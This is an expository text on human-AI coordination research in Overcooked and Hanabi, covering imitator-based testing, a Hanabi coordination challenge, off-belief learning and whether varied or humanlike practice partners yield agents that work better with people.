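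The agent also did better with the held-out imitator than an agent trained with an imitator did. Strouse and colleagues used these tests to choose which agents to try with people, so they still needed recordings of people for testing, though not for training.

The study with people randomized the order of agents and kitchens, because people improve as they play. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the imitator-trained one, though the difference was only narrowly significant ($p = 0.047$).

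Scores alone can miss differences in which agent people prefer. The imitator-trained agent delivered about as many soups as an agent from a population of 32 that had learned together, but people clearly preferred the imitator-trained one ($p = 0.003$).

Including a human partner in the comparison also helps, because it shows how far an agent falls short of an ordinary human teammate. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops questionnaires for rating teammates, uses a study in which 94 people each played six rounds of Hanabi, two with another person and two with each of two agents.

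The number of participants needed depends on how much scores vary. In the 56-person Hanabi experiment with piKL3, each average had a standard error of about 1.3 points, so single games varied with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 9.7. If separate groups each play one game, the number of people per agent needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

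A study needs about 165 people per agent to detect a difference of 3 points and nearly 1,500 to detect a difference of 1 point. Having everyone play with every agent usually reduces the number needed, because a strong player tends to score well with all of them.

Imitators make large samples easy to collect, but testing with them can rank agents in the wrong order. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues collected published Overcooked scores and adjusted them to the same game length. When paired with imitators, Fictitious Co-Play and their own split agent, trained with a similar population, tied for first place at 157 points. When paired with people, the split agent scored 165 and Fictitious Co-Play scored 119, behind two methods that had scored 134 and 105 with imitators. The figures come from different studies with different imitators and participants, which may account for much of the difference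 between the rankings.

### A Hanabi test with hidden imitators

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge of Dizdarević and colleagues is a standard test of this kind for Hanabi. Entrants may train their agents on 1,858 recorded two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. The agents are then tested by playing with the repaired imitators, two for the two-player game and two for the three-player game. The imitators run on the organisers' server, so entrants cannot train with them or inspect them.

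Entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for one run of 1,000 games. Their agent sees only what a player at the table would see. The organisers then publish the agent's average and median scores. In an optional second part, the agent predicts moves in human games that the organisers keep private.

The single run matters because entrants who tried repeatedly would otherwise be more likely to get a high score by luck. If an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of 0.3 points, someone who ran 20 equally good agents and reported only the best score would overstate the agents' quality by nearly 0.6 points on average.

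The table shows the first two-player results. The last row is for reference, because that agent used recordings that entrants cannot see.

| Agent | Recordings used | Average | Median | Cross-entropy on human moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.0 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | public games | 19.4 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.0 | 16 | 3.52 |
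| Other-Play (shuffled colours) | none | 13.9 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by anchored self-play | public games | 12.8 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | none | 10.2 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model given the conventions | none | 9.9 | 0 | – |
| Clone | public games | 2.1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a full-data clone | full collection | 22.6 | 23 | 5.00 |

The clone predicted human moves best of all the entrants and scored worst.

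Comparing an agent's median score with its average helps to show how it fails. Other-Play has a median of 19 but an average of 13.9, because it either works well with the imitators or loses all three lives and scores zero. If its surviving games averaged about 19 points, it must have scored zero in roughly a quarter of all its games.

Off-belief learning scores 1.6 points higher than the best response to a clone. The standard error of the gap is at most 0.44 points, so random variation in the cards cannot explain it. Because each row describes a single trained agent, random variation in training might.

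The reference row suggests that the imitator-trained agent would come out ahead with enough human data, but that score is inflated because the imitators used to test it were trained on the same recordings. Testing with an imitator can favour agents that trained with a similar one, as happened with the held-out imitator in the GAMMA study.

The examiners also represent a narrow group of players. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that the public two-player games average 23.45 points and include none that scored below 13. A separate collection from the same website averages 18.52. The full collection used to train the examiners has an average close to that of the public games, so the examiners probably resemble the site's better teams, and the ranking could be different for beginners.

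The order changed in three-player games, where DeepSeek-R1 came first with 14.6 points. But it played only 100 games, too few to show that it was better than the anchored clone, which scored 14.0. The best response to clones scored 11.9 and Fictitious Co-Play 11.6. Off-belief learning had no three-player version to test.

### How off-belief learning avoids private codes

In self-play, agents can give a hint an arbitrary meaning. If one copy of an agent starts pointing out red cards when its partner should discard, the other copy can learn to discard in response, and the pair then earns points by using this signal. Off-belief learning prevents this by changing what the agent assumes about the past.

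The agent evaluates each move as if a fixed reference policy $\pi_0$ had chosen every earlier move in the game, and as if the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$, will choose every later one. Given what it has seen, $\tau$, the value of an action $a$ is

$$Q(a \mid \tau) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \tau, \pi_0)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{future reward} \mid s, a, \pi_1\right],$$

where $s$ is a possible state of the game, including the hidden cards. At the first level, $\pi_0$ plays at random. A random player's hint conveys only its literal content, so the agent has no way to develop a private code.

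Suppose a partner tells a first-level agent that one of its cards is red, the team needs the red 2, and the only other visible red card is the 1 on the table. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5, so the card could be any of the nine remaining red cards, two of which are 2s. The agent therefore gives the card a 2/9 (22%) chance of being playable and does not play it.

A second-level agent is trained instead on the assumption that a first-level agent made the earlier moves. First-level agents choose hints for the literal information their partners can use. If they are three times as likely to give this hint when the card is playable as when it isn't, the chance that it is playable rises to $6/(6+7)$, or 46%. Each later level uses the previous one as its reference policy, and the table shows the fourth level. Separate training runs start from the same random player and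 follow the same steps, so they tend to produce agents with compatible habits.

These habits are also somewhat like people's. Although the agent had never seen a human game, it gave human moves a typical probability of 26%, compared with 5% for a random guess among the 20 moves. The other tested agents trained without recordings of human games did no better than random guessing on this measure. An agent can therefore learn humanlike play without human data, perhaps because people also begin with what a hint literally says.

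The method needs a simulator that can produce imagined deals consistent with what the player has seen, and another round of training for each extra level. That is manageable for a card game but much harder for a conversation.

### The same agents with another examiner

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested newer agents with the challenge's two-player imitators and with the beginner level of Will-Hanabi, a program that members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow their published conventions. They also tested each agent with partners from separate runs of the same training, which is known as *cross-play*. The agents played more games than the public challenge allows, so these scores are not official entries.

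| Agent | Separate runs of the same training | Challenge imitators | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6, with another learning algorithm | 24.3 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| High-entropy self-play | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
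| Self-play guided by a program from GPT-6 Astra | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

High-entropy self-play shows why success in cross-play does not imply success with people. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) reward agents for keeping their choices random during training. In their example game, two players each choose one of three actions. The players earn 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if they choose one of each, and earn 1 if either chooses the third. Without the reward for randomness, self-play agents settle on the first or second action at random, so separately trained agents average 0 points together. With enough of this reward, they all prefer the third action, which always earns 1.

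In Hanabi this makes separate runs almost perfectly compatible, but they agree on a way of playing that suits neither examiner.

Off-belief learning scored 1.3 points less with the challenge's imitators than in the original test. That drop is nearly as large as its lead over the best response to a clone. The two set-ups cannot have been identical, because the imitators averaged 23.8 points with each other in the later test and 22.8 in the original. Chirra and colleagues did not test an agent that had practised with an imitator, so it is unclear which of the two methods is better.

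The choice of test partner made a much bigger difference. Off-belief learning and the program written without conventions scored almost the same with the imitators, but their scores differed by nearly 10 points with Will-Hanabi. The imitators' memory and their long practice with copies of themselves may help them work around an unusual hint that Will-Hanabi misreads. Nobody has yet shown which of the two handles such hints more like a person, so for now an agent should have to pass with both.

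The guided self-play agent did best with both examiners. GPT-6 Astra first turned the published conventions into a program. A neural network then learned by self-play, with a loss that also encouraged it to match the program's moves:

$$L = L_{\text{self-play}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{match}}.$$

This resembles the anchored training behind the imitators, but it uses a written rulebook instead of recorded games. It still depends on human knowledge, since people wrote the conventions and language models learn from human text. Where people have written down how they coordinate, their instructions may be more useful than a small set of recordings, but few of the habits people bring to a kitchen or a road are written down.

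### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that a self-play agent, whose only training partner is itself, works better with new people if it trains in many different kitchens. Habits that depend on one floor plan are of little use in another, so the agent has to learn more general ones.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combines this idea with Fictitious Co-Play. It takes six agents that trained in generated kitchens, keeps early, middle and late copies of each, and trains the main agent with them in more generated kitchens. In a study with 73 people, this agent scored higher than five others in two kitchens that it had never trained in, although four of the five had. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. The study shows how to make better use of variety, but not whether variety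 is better than human data, because none of the five had trained with an imitator.

More variety among the practice partners did not always produce an agent that worked better with people. The researchers measured how much the partners differed in their choice of action, on a scale where 0 means they were identical. Their own partners scored 0.30 and those of Fictitious Co-Play 0.31. A method designed to produce partners with different conventions scored 0.43, but its agent did worse with people. The agents differed in other ways too, so this is only a hint that the kind of variety matters more than the amount.

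The main agent may have benefited most from partners of varying skill. The researchers could predict from the agent's internal state whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late copy, and the prediction improved as the game went on. In one position in Coordination Ring, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot with a well-trained partner. With a beginner, it used the onion to fill the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

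### Likeness or variety

An imitator resembles people, but it also does things that the agent itself would not do. Training with any unfamiliar partner could help break the rigid habits of self-play, so when an imitator-trained agent beats a self-play agent, the result does not show that the resemblance to people helped.

In the corridor example, 80% of people always step right and the rest always step left. A population of self-play robots would contain about as many that step left as right. A robot that practised with them, and could remember its partner, would have no preference at a first meeting and would pass a stranger half the time. But because its training partners varied, it would have learned to watch which way its partner steps, so over 20 meetings with the same person it would pass 97.5% of the time on average. A robot trained with a pooled imitator would always step right, because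 the imitator usually steps right, as most people do. It would pass 80% of the time, at the first meeting and at the twentieth.

Variety is enough only if the practice partners happen to include something like what people do. Suppose a task has $K$ equally likely conventions and people use one of them. The chance that at least one of $N$ separately trained agents finds it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{N}.$$

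With 36 agents, success is practically certain if there are two conventions, but the chance falls to 3.5% if there are 1,000. Overcooked has few sensible ways to share a kitchen, while Hanabi has a huge number of possible codes for hints. This may be why Fictitious Co-Play beat imitator-trained agents in Overcooked but scored 5.4 points less than an imitator-trained agent in two-player Hanabi, although its population there contained 36 agents and 144 frozen copies. The researchers trained only one such agent in Hanabi, and the gap nearly disappeared in three-player games. In Overcooked V2, which requires more communication, Fictitious Co-Play does badly even when its partners aren't people. In one kitchen it averaged 22 points with its own training partner and 1 with a separately trained one.

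The Overcooked result is also weaker evidence against imitators than it looks. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen and divided them between the practice imitator and the held-out one, so the practice imitator learned from only two or three. The study shows that when recordings are scarce, training with varied partners can beat training with a poor imitator, but it doesn't show that it would beat training with a good one.

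Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that the advantage of variety also depends on the agent's design. When tested with unfamiliar simulated partners, their undivided agent averaged 102.5 points after training with an imitator and 133.0 after training with Fictitious Co-Play. For their split agent, the averages were closer, at 151.6 and 157.0. Variety may have been compensating for a weakness that the split design removed. The test also favoured Fictitious Co-Play, because two of the three test partners, a self-play agent and a random player, were much like the partners used in its training.

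In Forced Coordination, the imitator-trained agents did better, both in simulation and with people. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suspect that this is because a third of the partners in Fictitious Co-Play are untrained. In that kitchen, an agent earns no reward and learns nothing when it practices with an untrained partner. A varied set of partners can therefore harm an agent's training by including some that no real person resembles.

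People also rated the imitator-trained agents better on every question, although they generally got lower scores with those agents. Practice with humanlike partners might make an agent more pleasant to work with. But the ratings came from separate groups of 47 and 24 people, and the results conflict with the preferences that Strouse and colleagues recorded.

The economic game supports the explanation that likeness to people matters, since a rule trained with rational players who varied in generosity lost to one trained with imitators. The GAMMA experiment comes closest to separating the effects of likeness and variety in a cooperative game. Fitting a generative model to simulated players gave the agent more styles to practise with, and its scores with people rose. Steering the same model towards human play narrowed the range of styles, yet the scores rose again, which should not have happened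 if only variety mattered. However, the second gain was convincing in only one of the two kitchens, and retraining the decoder on human games may have made the partners more skilful as well as more humanlike.

A cleaner experiment would train each agent with one of two sets of partners. The sets would be equal in number, skill and variety, but only one would be built around human play. The experiment would then test the agents with people whose play was not in the recordings, both at a first meeting and after many games together.
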